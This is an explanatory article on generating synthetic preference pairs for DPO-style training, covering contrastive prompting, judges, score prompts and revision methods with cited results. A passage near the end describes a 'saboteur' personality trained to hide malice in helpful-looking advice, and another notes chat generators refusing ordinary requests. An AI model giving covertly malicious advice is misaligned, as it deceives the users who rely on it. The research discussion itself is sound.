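# Generating Synthetic Preference Data with Language Models: Prompting Strategies and Structured Output

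## What is a preference pair, and why have a language model write one?

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chat assistants, train on large collections of such pairs late in a model's development, when it can already answer questions and the remaining work is to make it answer them well. Together with its prompt, a pair forms a triplet. Here is an invented one:

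| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My bread came out dense. What went wrong? |
| Chosen | The dough probably needed longer to rise. Let it double in size before baking, which can take two hours in a cool kitchen. If it never doubles, the yeast may be dead: stir some into warm water and see whether it foams. |
| Rejected | Bread can come out dense for a number of reasons, and even experienced bakers run into the problem. Baking takes patience and practice. Keep experimenting with your recipe and your technique, and the results will improve. |

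The rejected response contains nothing false, but it is less useful to someone with a dense loaf. As Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, and need not be correct in any absolute sense.

For years, people read the responses and decided which was better. Now a language model often makes that decision, and sometimes it deliberately writes one good response and one bad one so that no one has to judge them. How well this works depends heavily on the prompt and the required answer format.

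### How training uses a triplet

The older method trains a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Training assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley-Terry model), and adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. This works, but it requires training more than one model and sampling new responses throughout reinforcement learning.

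Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave the separate reward model out. Their method, DPO for short, starts from a mathematical fact about the penalised objective: its best solution has a known form, in which each response keeps its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Turn that around, and the reward becomes an expression in the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that is very expensive to estimate because it sums over every possible response. That term depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of one response from the reward of another response to the same prompt, and it vanishes, which is why the two halves of a pair have to share a prompt. What remains is a loss, a number that training drives down:

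$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is the loss for a single triplet, and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for winning) and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for losing). The trained model, whose weights are $\theta$, gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after prompt $x$. The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the trained model from before DPO began, gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The log-ratio of the two, $h(y)$, is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets $\beta$, a positive constant that controls how far the trained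 model may move from the reference.

For example, after some training the log-ratio might be +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The trained model then gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected response about 0.37 times. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. This is down from about 0.69 before training, when the two models gave the same probabilities and the margin was 0.

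If a labeller swaps the labels on the same two responses by mistake, the margin becomes −0.3 and the loss about 0.85. The update also grows, because DPO gives a pair more weight the more the model's current ordering disagrees with the label. At this point in training, the weight is 0.57 for the mislabelled pair and 0.43 for the correctly labelled one.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same margin of 0.3 even though the trained model has become less likely to write either response. Lambert says this happens often. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training tool, notes that the gap typically widens because the rejected response becomes less likely. Anyone making pairs should therefore take as much care over the rejected response as over the chosen one.

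### The price of asking people

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Human labelling cost less in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined human and automatic labelling. Each human-labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took from ten seconds to five minutes, but the work still occupied a team of fewer than 20 annotators for about nine months. Harder material takes longer to label. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent 419 seconds (about seven minutes) simply choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. The differences in price probably depend a lot on what the annotators had to read.

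Human preference data is slow to collect as well as expensive. Most buyers use a specialist vendor, and Lambert reports that even a small contract costs about $500,000. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early batches. Work in high-demand fields such as mathematics must be booked weeks ahead. The comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, because they help most when the responses come from the current model or a close relative. Smaller teams cannot rely on published data instead. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

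In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic pairs train worse models than human pairs when the budget, rather than the number of pairs, is held fixed. They estimated the cost of a human pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and priced a synthetic pair at one to two cents. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and had another language model compare the results with reference answers. Most of the benefit from synthetic pairs came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. On helpfulness, human pairs became competitive only at $13,000, where they overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, human pairs did not catch up at any budget tested. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally gave worse results than spending it all on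 the better one.

So synthetic data does better at first, but adding more eventually stops helping, at least with a small generator. Banerjee and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters and leave open what a stronger one would do. The pattern fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but more biased. More data averages out noise, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the generator makes every time.

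### Two ways to get a label without a person

Suppose a developer wants a pair for the bread question. The developer can prompt the generator with the question twice to get two different answers, then give both to a judge, a language model that picks the better one. The label then comes from comparing the finished answers. Alternatively, the developer can prompt the generator for a specific, practical answer and then for a vague one, and mark the practical answer as chosen without reading either. This is a label by construction, because it follows from how each answer was produced.

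Judged labels go back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for this kind of training. One model wrote two responses to a prompt that invited harmful behaviour. A second model was given the two as options (A) and (B), with a written principle such as a request to pick the less harmful one, and the probabilities it assigned to the two letters became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness; for helpfulness the team still relied on 135,296 human ones. Labels by construction came later. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) ranked responses by the size of the model and the quality of the prompt behind them, and *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gave one model two opposed instructions.

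Developers now construct pairs in several ways. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the letter rule and once without it, then pairs both poems with the prompt that contains the rule. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. In *PLURAL* (2026), a model receives a person's answers to a survey about values and writes the whole triplet: a question this person might ask an AI, the answer they would prefer, and one they would like less. Judged labels are still more common, though. According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets rely on a strong model to rate other models' responses.

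A label by construction is free once the responses exist, but a judge's label can cost more than the responses themselves. Banerjee and colleagues spent $15.56 generating text for their helpfulness data and $1,052.67 judging it. The ratio is extreme because their judge was larger than their generator and voted 32 times on every pair, but even a single vote per pair would have cost about twice as much as generating the text.

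Judged and constructed labels also go wrong in different ways. Two samples from one prompt are often close in quality, as Yang and colleagues argue, and a judge's choice between near-equals is partly noise. A constructed label goes wrong when the generator does not follow its prompt, or when the supposedly weaker setup writes the better answer. Kim and colleagues admit that their ranking rule was often wrong. They had five responses to each of 10,000 questions, enough for 100,000 pairs, but trained on only 13,000. They discarded responses with openings such as "I don't know", filtered by length, and kept a pair only if a reward model trained on a question-and-answer website agreed with the label. That reward model is a kind of judge, so using it reduces the work saved by constructing labels. The saving from any such method depends on how much checking its labels need.

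### Prompts, temperature and on-policy data

A zero-shot prompt gives the generator only instructions. A few-shot prompt adds a small number of worked examples, called demonstrations. Judges can also receive either kind of prompt. Bai and colleagues showed theirs several solved comparisons before each new one. Kim and colleagues derived labels from the number of demonstrations, treating a model that had seen five as better than the same model with one.

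Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Judged pairs need some of this randomness, because near temperature 0 a model asked the same question twice gives practically the same answer twice, which leaves nothing to compare. Pairs written from two different prompts don't need it, since the prompts yield different answers at any temperature.

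Preference data is on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts). People often use the term more loosely, for responses from the same family of models. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that using on-policy data matters. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt, at temperature 1, from the model they were about to train, and scored them with a reward model. Training on pairs of the best and worst responses produced a better model than training on the same number of pairs from the original human-annotated dataset, whose responses came from elsewhere. Khaki and colleagues credit the on-policy responses. But the best and worst of 16 also lie further apart than the responses in most ready-made pairs, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the on-policy responses or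 the wider gap made the difference. Supporters of the recipe behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 hold that the contrast between the responses matters more than which model wrote them.

Contrasting instructions make this distinction less clear. If a prompt tells the trained model to write the vague bread answer, the model has written the text itself, but it might seldom give that answer when a user simply asks about bread.

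### What a generator has to deliver

Pairs are worth training on only if their labels are right, the pairs differ from one another, and a program can read them. Correct labels matter because the loss is computed as if every label were right, as the swapped label in the DPO example shows.

A lack of variety is harder to spot, because each pair may look fine on its own. Banerjee and colleagues began every conversation from a randomly drawn persona to vary the topics, but adding more pairs eventually stopped helping. The helpfulness win rate of one of their models, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the largest synthetic budget, $1,000, which buys nearly 100,000 pairs. They suspect that further pairs from one small generator and one judge added less and less new information.

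The output also has to be readable by a program. Training software needs each triplet as separate named fields, and generators often supply them in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. In a minimal example from Hugging Face, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". A person could pick out the two answers from almost any reply, but with 100,000 replies a program has to do it. If a reply opens with a friendly remark, leaves out a label or runs the two answers together, the program may lose the pair or, worse, put text in the wrong field.

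## How do two contrasting prompts produce a chosen and a rejected response?

In reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), Yang and colleagues start with a conversation that ends at the label "Assistant:", where a language model would write the next reply. They make two copies, changing the label to "Assistant (giving a helpful response):" in one and "Assistant (giving an unhelpful response):" in the other. The generator continues each copy once. The helpful copy produces the chosen response, and the unhelpful copy produces the rejected one. They then store both responses with the original conversation, without the added phrases, so that the trained model learns to be helpful without being asked.

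Yang and colleagues recommend that the two prompts differ in the quality the developer cares about and otherwise match as closely as possible in wording. A long, formal positive prompt and a short, rude negative one would yield responses that differ in length and tone as well as helpfulness, and training would reward all three differences alike. Matching the wording often deserves more attention than strengthening the contrast, because the models in these experiments responded to very small hints. For instance, phrases that mentioned politeness led the trained model to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of those phrases.

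They wrote a different number of phrase pairs for each of three tasks:

| Task | Phrase pairs | Example of a positive phrase | Its negative counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 16 | (ethical and moral response) | (unethical and immoral response) |
| Helpfulness | 1 | (giving a helpful response) | (giving an unhelpful response) |
| Story outlines | 3 | Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns: | Here is a very generic outline: |

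The harmlessness phrases mirror the sixteen instructions that Bai and colleagues gave their judge, and the program draws one pair at random for each conversation. Not all pairs follow the matching rule, since one contrasts "politically correct response" with "racist, sexist, socially biased response". For outlines, the phrases replace the opening words of the reply. To widen the contrast, earlier assistant turns in the conversation get the opposite phrase, so in the copy that ends by calling for a helpful response, the previous replies are labeled "unhelpful".

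### How often is the label wrong?

A simple model shows how often chance alone spoils a construction label. Suppose that quality is a single number, that responses to each prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the two prompts shift the means apart by $d$. The chosen response's quality minus the rejected one's then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The label is wrong whenever this difference is negative:

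$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The label is wrong 50% of the time with no shift, about 24% with a shift of 1, and about 8% with a shift of 2.

Yang and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge would be under the same assumptions. The judge scores two samples from one ordinary prompt, each with a random error, also of standard deviation 1. It picks the better response 75% of the time. Contrasting prompts therefore give cleaner labels than this judge does once they shift the means apart by more than about 0.95. If the judge's error were half as large, it would be right about 85% of the time, and the prompts would need a shift of about 1.5 to match it. The case for contrasting prompts therefore depends on how accurate the available judge is.

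A judge is least accurate on close pairs. When two responses differ in quality by at most 0.2, the simulated judge picks the better one only 52.8% of the time. Contrasting prompts with a shift of 3 label 57.4% of these pairs correctly, but a shift that large leaves few close pairs in the data, and the other pairs may be too easy for a model to learn much from.

The labels in the actual experiments were much less accurate than a shift of 1 would give. Yang and colleagues checked them against a separate reward model they had trained on human preferences. For helpfulness, it agreed with 68% of the construction labels when the generator had 7 billion parameters and 74% at 30 billion. For harmlessness, it agreed with 54% and 60%. In the normal model, 68% corresponds to a shift of only about 0.66. The reward model's own mistakes probably lower these figures, but a developer who uses such phrases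 should still expect a substantial share of wrong labels. Judged labels agreed with the reward model even less often, at 56% and 66% for helpfulness and 44% and 46% for harmlessness.

### The 7B and 30B experiments

Yang and colleagues generated the pairs with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, base models that Meta released in 2023. A base model has learned only to continue text and has had no training as an assistant. They trained LLaMA-7B in every case, with roughly 40,000 prompts per task. They used the older training method, which needs a reward model (they call it a preference model), rather than DPO. Their main comparison was with a model trained on judged pairs, for which the same LLaMA wrote two responses to the ordinary prompt and then chose between them.

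People compared the two trained models' answers to 200 prompts per task. After rescaling, the two models' scores add up to 9, so a tie gives each model 4.5. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared answers to 1,000 prompts.

| What was compared | People, 7B generator (RLCD / judged) | GPT-4, 7B: share preferring RLCD | People, 30B generator (RLCD / judged) | GPT-4, 30B: share preferring RLCD |
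|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 / 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 4.64 / 4.36 | 71.0% | 4.50 / 4.50 | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 / 4.24 | 35.9% |

With the 7B generator, RLCD wins every comparison, mostly by a wide margin, partly because the 7B judge was very bad. When Yang and colleagues tested the preference models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs, the one trained on harmlessness data labelled by the judge agreed with people only 35.6% of the time, well below chance. They suspect that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may favour the worse one because the word "harmful" appears in the question. RLCD's preference model reached 52.4%, hardly better than guessing. On helpfulness the two models were closer, at 64.4% for RLCD and 60.6%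 for the one trained on the judge's labels. Length may also have influenced the comparisons, since the RLCD model's answers on the helpfulness task averaged 118 tokens, compared with 35 for the other model.

At 30B the advantage mostly disappears. The preference models agree with people almost equally often on helpfulness (66.7% and 66.2%), and people see almost no difference between the trained models on that task. GPT-4 prefers the model trained on judged data for both helpfulness and outlines. The helpfulness result is close enough to 50% to be chance, but the outline result, 64.1% to 35.9%, is not. People leaned slightly the other way on outlines, and Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may disagree with people more at this level of quality. They may be right, but even on the human scores, a fourfold increase in the generator's size reduced a large advantage to almost none.

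A variant of the experiment helps show why. Yang and colleagues kept the responses from the contrasting prompts but replaced the construction labels with LLaMA's own judgments of each pair. Because the responses were the same, only the labels could explain a difference. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on construction labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. At 30B, the figures were 54.6% for harmlessness, 53.2% for helpfulness on the same prompts, 47.3% on the helpfulness task and 36.4% for outlines. These are close to the 30B figures in the table, which suggests that with a competent judge, it made little difference whether the responses came from contrasting prompts or an ordinary one.

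Label accuracy alone can't explain this result, because RLCD's helpfulness labels were still more accurate at 30B when measured with the separate reward model (74% against 66%). Judged pairs may be harder, so the model may learn more from each correct label. That would also fit the suggestion by Yang and colleagues, who used the same phrases at both sizes, to use weaker phrases with larger generators.

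RLCD's success at 7B depended on its negative prompt and can't be explained by a stronger positive prompt alone. When the researchers used the positive prompt for both responses and let the judge choose between them, the resulting model did no better against RLCD than the model trained on ordinary judged pairs.

### Later tests, with DPO and newer models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, reused RLCD's phrases with DPO. Their generators were Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they had first trained to follow instructions. Since the construction labels were noisy, they gave every pair a score. For a question $q$, a positive prompt $p_+$, a negative prompt $p_-$ and responses $a_1$ (from the positive prompt) and $a_2$ (from the negative one), the score is

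$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1\mid p_-,q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2\mid p_-,q)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the generator gives a response. Each logarithm measures how much better a response fits the positive prompt than the negative one. If the response from the positive prompt reads as though it could equally well have come from the negative one, $R$ is small or even negative, and the label is suspect.

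Liu and colleagues subtract a multiple of this score from the margin inside the DPO loss. With their settings, at the start of training, a pair with a score of 20 gets a weight of about 0.98 and a pair with a score of −20 gets about 0.02, so a badly scored pair has almost no effect on training.

The score works well for small models. On pairs that Llama 2 7B wrote from contrasting prompts, the score agreed with human labels 79.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% when the same model was asked directly which response was better. Even the 70B version reached only 66.2% when asked directly. GPT-4 was still a better judge than the score, at 87.4%. The score was also nearly useless on text from other sources, where it agreed with human labels only 51.0% of the time.

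To test what each part of the method contributed, GPT-4 compared the full method with versions that left out one part. On prompts about safety, it preferred the full method in 53% of comparisons and the version without contrasting prompts in 24%. Against a version that kept the contrasting prompts but dropped the score, the split was 30% to 17%, with the rest tied. So in this DPO test, varying the prompts mattered more than scoring the pairs. The full method also improved Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, two other models from 2023, over their starting points, but those runs didn't include a competing model trained on judged data.

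All of these generators are small and old by 2026 standards, and there seems to be no published rerun of the RLCD comparison with current ones. Recent developers' practice is weaker evidence, but it mostly favours judges. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to sample four responses to each prompt at temperature 1, have a 120-billion-parameter judge score them, and pair the best with the worst. RLCD lost its advantage in roughly this situation, when a judge a quarter of that size matched it.

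*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows that a prompt expected to produce better responses can produce worse ones. Its developers sampled responses under a plain system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and under one with an added request for more verbose answers. Contrary to their expectation, the plain prompt gave better responses. On their 8-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred the plain response for 54.2% of prompts and the verbose one for 19.9%, with the rest tied. If they had labelled the verbose responses as chosen without checking, about 73% of the labels on untied pairs would have been wrong according to the judge. The prompts were not a good and a bad version in RLCD's sense, but a developer who asks for detail on the assumption that it improves responses runs the same risk of mislabelling pairs.

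### Asking for a score out of ten

A developer can ask for responses of different grades instead of naming opposite qualities. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, put one sentence in front of the user's prompt. For the chosen response, it requests a "top-notch response that merits a perfect score of 10 out of 10". For the rejected response, it requests a "good response" that merits "a perfect score of" 3 out of 10. The developer can raise the lower score as training goes on to make the rejected response harder to tell from the chosen one.

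They tested this in three rounds. In each, the current model wrote new pairs and then trained on them. The rejected score rose from 3 to 5 to 7 according to the results, although the description of the method gives 9 for the last round. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model to produce a win rate, corrected here for length. Mistral-7B, which had already gone through one round of preference training on an existing dataset, started at 21.5% and rose to 23.4%, 24.2% and 25.9% over the three rounds. With the rejected score fixed at 3, its win rate stayed between 22.8% and 23.7%, so the later gains do seem to come from narrowing the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. The instruction-tuned version went from 30.4% to 34.5%. Scores on MT-Bench, a smaller test of conversational ability, barely changed.

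For comparison, Xu and colleagues had Mistral-7B judge its own ordinary responses. It gave around 80% of them a 4 out of 5, which left few score differences for building pairs, and the model trained this way scored 19.7%. This result repeats RLCD's finding at 7B with a newer model and a DPO-style loss. However, the starting model had already learned from someone else's preference labels, so the method still relied on existing preference data.

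Ratings from a separate reward model confirmed that requesting higher scores produced better responses on average. This needed checking because a language model asked for a 3 may not write a worse response than when asked for a 7. Some responses also repeated the requested score, with openings such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer", which Xu and colleagues removed with a pattern-matching filter. Left in the data, these openings would perfectly predict the label without making the response more useful to a user.

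### When the generator refuses, or overacts

RLCD's phrases work on a base model as a description of the text to come, but a chat model may treat a negative phrase as an instruction to misbehave and refuse. This is a problem for harmlessness data, because the positive prompt is often meant to produce a polite refusal too. Suppose contrasting prompts would normally give 92% correct labels, but 40% of the negative prompts produce refusals as good as the chosen responses. Labels on those pairs are no better than chance, so overall accuracy falls to 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 75%. If the positive prompt produced a cautious partial answer and the negative one a flat refusal, the label might be backwards.

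Refusing to answer an ordinary question, such as why bread came out dense, is unhelpful, so the label is still correct. However, the pair teaches the trained model little beyond not refusing.

Liu and colleagues argue that their method can still work on models with safety training, since the rejected response only has to be worse than the chosen one, not dangerous. That is true, but it doesn't help when the model gives the same refusal to both prompts, because neither response is then worse.

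The opposite failure is a rejected response that is a caricature. Told to be unhelpful about the dense loaf, a model might reply that nobody cares about bread. The label is correct, but the trained model would rarely write this, so making it less likely achieves little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the related argument that once the two responses contrast enough, making the rejected one worse helps little, and the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. On that view, a caricature mostly wastes a pair, though the model could also learn its exaggerated tone as a spurious feature.

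The closest test of asking a chat model outright for a bad answer is in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). They trained a judge rather than an assistant, using supervised training on written judgments, so the result carries over to DPO only by analogy. In one version, an instruction-tuned Mixtral model wrote a bad response to the user's question. In the other, it altered the question slightly and wrote a good response to the altered question, which then served as the rejected response to the original. On RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses, the untrained judge scored 75.4, judges trained on the bad responses scored 80.7, and judges trained on good responses to altered questions scored 83.8.

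Asking for a bad answer worked, but asking for a competent answer to a different question worked better. The reason is unclear, partly because Wang and colleagues don't report how often the generator refused to write a bad answer or exaggerated its flaws. One plausible explanation is that the misdirected answers may have been fluent and serious, so a judge had to read the question to see what was wrong with them.

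Current models can write contrasting pairs on request. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for judges, prompted Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to write 150 candidate pairs, and 131 passed automatic checks of coherence, grounding in the source documents and adherence. But these pairs were for testing judges, and nobody trained a model on them. Asking for a flawed answer about a document is also a much milder request than asking for a toxic one.

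Several developers avoid the problem by prompting only for the good side. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wanted to give small chat models a particular personality. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen responses with about ten first-person statements of character in its system prompt. The model to be trained answered the same prompts with no special instructions, and its answers became the rejected responses. No model has to act badly, and the rejected responses are ones the trained model actually writes. However, because the two sides come from different models, the pairs also reflect any other differences between GLM's writing and the smaller model's.

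One of the eleven personalities was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. For this personality, the malicious answers were the chosen responses, and GLM wrote enough of them to train on. Evidently, an instruction-tuned model will produce some bad answers if its prompt gives it a character to play, and this may work better than simply asking for a harmful response.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a version for safety training that needs only one model. A system prompt makes the model refuse a dangerous request. This refusal becomes the chosen response, and the model's usual answer becomes the rejected one. The developers also tried human-written refusals as the chosen responses, but adopted the model's own. The method makes use of the model's tendency to refuse, but it produces useful pairs only when the model's usual answer is unsafe.

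When the data must include harmful text that the model wouldn't write unprompted, that text can come from another source. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) used existing toxic text, such as hate speech datasets, as the rejected responses. A model trained for this purpose wrote an instruction that each text could answer, and a well-behaved model then answered the same instruction to supply the chosen response. For ordinary mistakes, *SeaPO* (2025) asks a model to insert a named error into an existing response instead of asking for a bad answer in general, and then has a model check whether the error is there.

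## What changes when one response is written from the other, or both in one call?

A model that inserts an error into a finished response has that response in its context, but RLCD's generator writes the unhelpful answer about the dense loaf without access to the helpful one. One answer might discuss rising times and the other flour, or one might use a list and the other a single paragraph, and a model trained on the pair learns from all of these differences at once.

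There are two ways to generate the second response with the first in context. In rewriting, a separate call receives the finished first response and produces an altered version. In single-call generation, the model writes both responses in one output, so the first is in context when it starts the second.

Seeing the first response makes it easier to keep topic, structure and length steady while changing one thing. It can also make the label more reliable. The simple model of RLCD's label errors assumed that the quality of one response says nothing about the quality of the other. A rewrite, however, inherits many of the original's strengths and weaknesses. If the two qualities have correlation $\rho$, the chance of a wrong label becomes

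$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where $d$ is again the average difference in quality. With $d=1$, independent responses give a wrong label about 24% of the time, and a correlation of 0.8 cuts this to about 6%. The catch is that a light edit usually changes the quality less. At a correlation of 0.8, rewriting gives cleaner labels only if it keeps at least 45% of the original difference.

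Shared text also changes which tokens DPO trains on. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it. If both responses open with the same fifty tokens, those tokens contribute equally to $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ and cancel out of the loss. DPO then trains only on the tokens from the first difference onward.

The main risk is that the second response copies the first. It may repeat phrases, or it may be the same response with one detail damaged, such as the good bread answer with "two hours" changed to "two minutes". The trained model learns little from such a copy. The two responses also continue with identical sentences after the changed word. DPO lowers the probability of those sentences in the rejected response, and because the same network handles both contexts, their probability may fall in the chosen response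 too.

### Improving the model's own answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that best isolates the effect of seeing the other response. Its method, CLAIR, uses an answer from the model to be trained, in this case Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the rejected response. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, then revises that answer to produce the chosen response.

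D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prompt GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer" so that it is clearer, more correct and more engaging. The model reasons about possible improvements before writing the revision, which must copy everything that needs no correction and must not mention that it is a revision. The researchers started from 32,000 prompts and kept about 29,000 pairs, after discarding replies in the wrong format and revisions that changed the length too much.

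In one example, Llama had to judge a statement about a table of five restaurants, and it counted two in Paris in one line of its answer and three in another. The revision kept the outline and corrected the count, but it also added an unnecessary remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Even a revision prompted to be minimal can introduce irrelevant differences.

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also answered the same prompts without seeing Llama's answers. In both datasets, a strong model wrote the chosen responses and Llama wrote the rejected ones. *DCRM* (2025) classifies preference datasets by response source and labelling method, and the two would look alike on those criteria. Training on them nevertheless produced very different models. The table shows each model's gain, in percentage points, over Llama's starting score of 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known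 answers. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens found in both responses divided by the number found in at least one.

| How the pairs were made | Token overlap | Best gain, DPO | Best gain, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo answers without seeing Llama's answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judges two Llama answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
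| Existing judged answers from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |

Revised answers did far better than fresh ones with either training method. Supervised training on the fresh answers alone raised the score by 2.45 points, so the damage came from pairing them with Llama's rejected answers, not from the fresh answers themselves. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that training exploits any difference between the responses, and most differences between two unrelated answers may have nothing to do with quality.

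However, CLAIR's large gain required training with APO-zero instead of DPO. DPO can widen the gap between the two responses while making both less likely. APO-zero explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which makes sense when the chosen response is better than anything the model would write. With DPO, having GPT-4 Turbo judge two of Llama's answers worked better than having it revise one.

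These gains are also for whichever of 18 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) scored best on the test itself. Averaged over all 18, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points, while CLAIR with DPO lost 1.68. On a later version of the test, with different questions, the best DPO gains were almost equal, at 5.05 points for CLAIR and 5.20 for the judged Llama answers. The safest conclusion is that pairing a model's answer with a strong model's revision of it works better than pairing it with an answer the strong model wrote independently. Whether revision also beats ordinary judged pairs depends on the training method and perhaps on the test.

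Two responses sampled separately from the same model already have much of the similarity that rewriting is supposed to provide. Two Llama samples share 39% of their tokens, compared with 43% for an answer and its revision. Turning an answer into its revision took an average of 1,108 single-character edits, while turning one Llama sample into the other took 1,258.

CLAIR needs a stronger model for every revision. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, reduced this dependence by training a model to revise its own answers. Their method, SynPO, needs 18,000 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo at the outset, and then repeats the following steps:

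1. The current model answers the 18,000 prompts.
2. The researchers train a copy of the starting model to turn those answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy is the response improver.
3. The current model answers a fresh set of prompts, which another copy of the model has written from random keywords, and the improver rewrites each answer.
4. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen response, and the starting model's answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one. A small scoring model keeps only the pairs with a large gap in quality.
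5. The researchers train the starting model again on the pairs collected so far. They use SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

In the first round, the improver rewrites an answer from the starting model, which also supplies the rejected response. From the second round on, the improver rewrites a better model's answer while the rejected response still comes from the starting model, so the two responses in a pair are no longer an original and its rewrite.

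Dong and colleagues applied SynPO to 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that had already gone through ordinary instruction training. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Best and worst of five samples, four rounds | 11.6% | 14.2% |
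| Model judges its own responses, four rounds | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| SynPO, one round | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| SynPO, four rounds | 34.0% | 32.1% |

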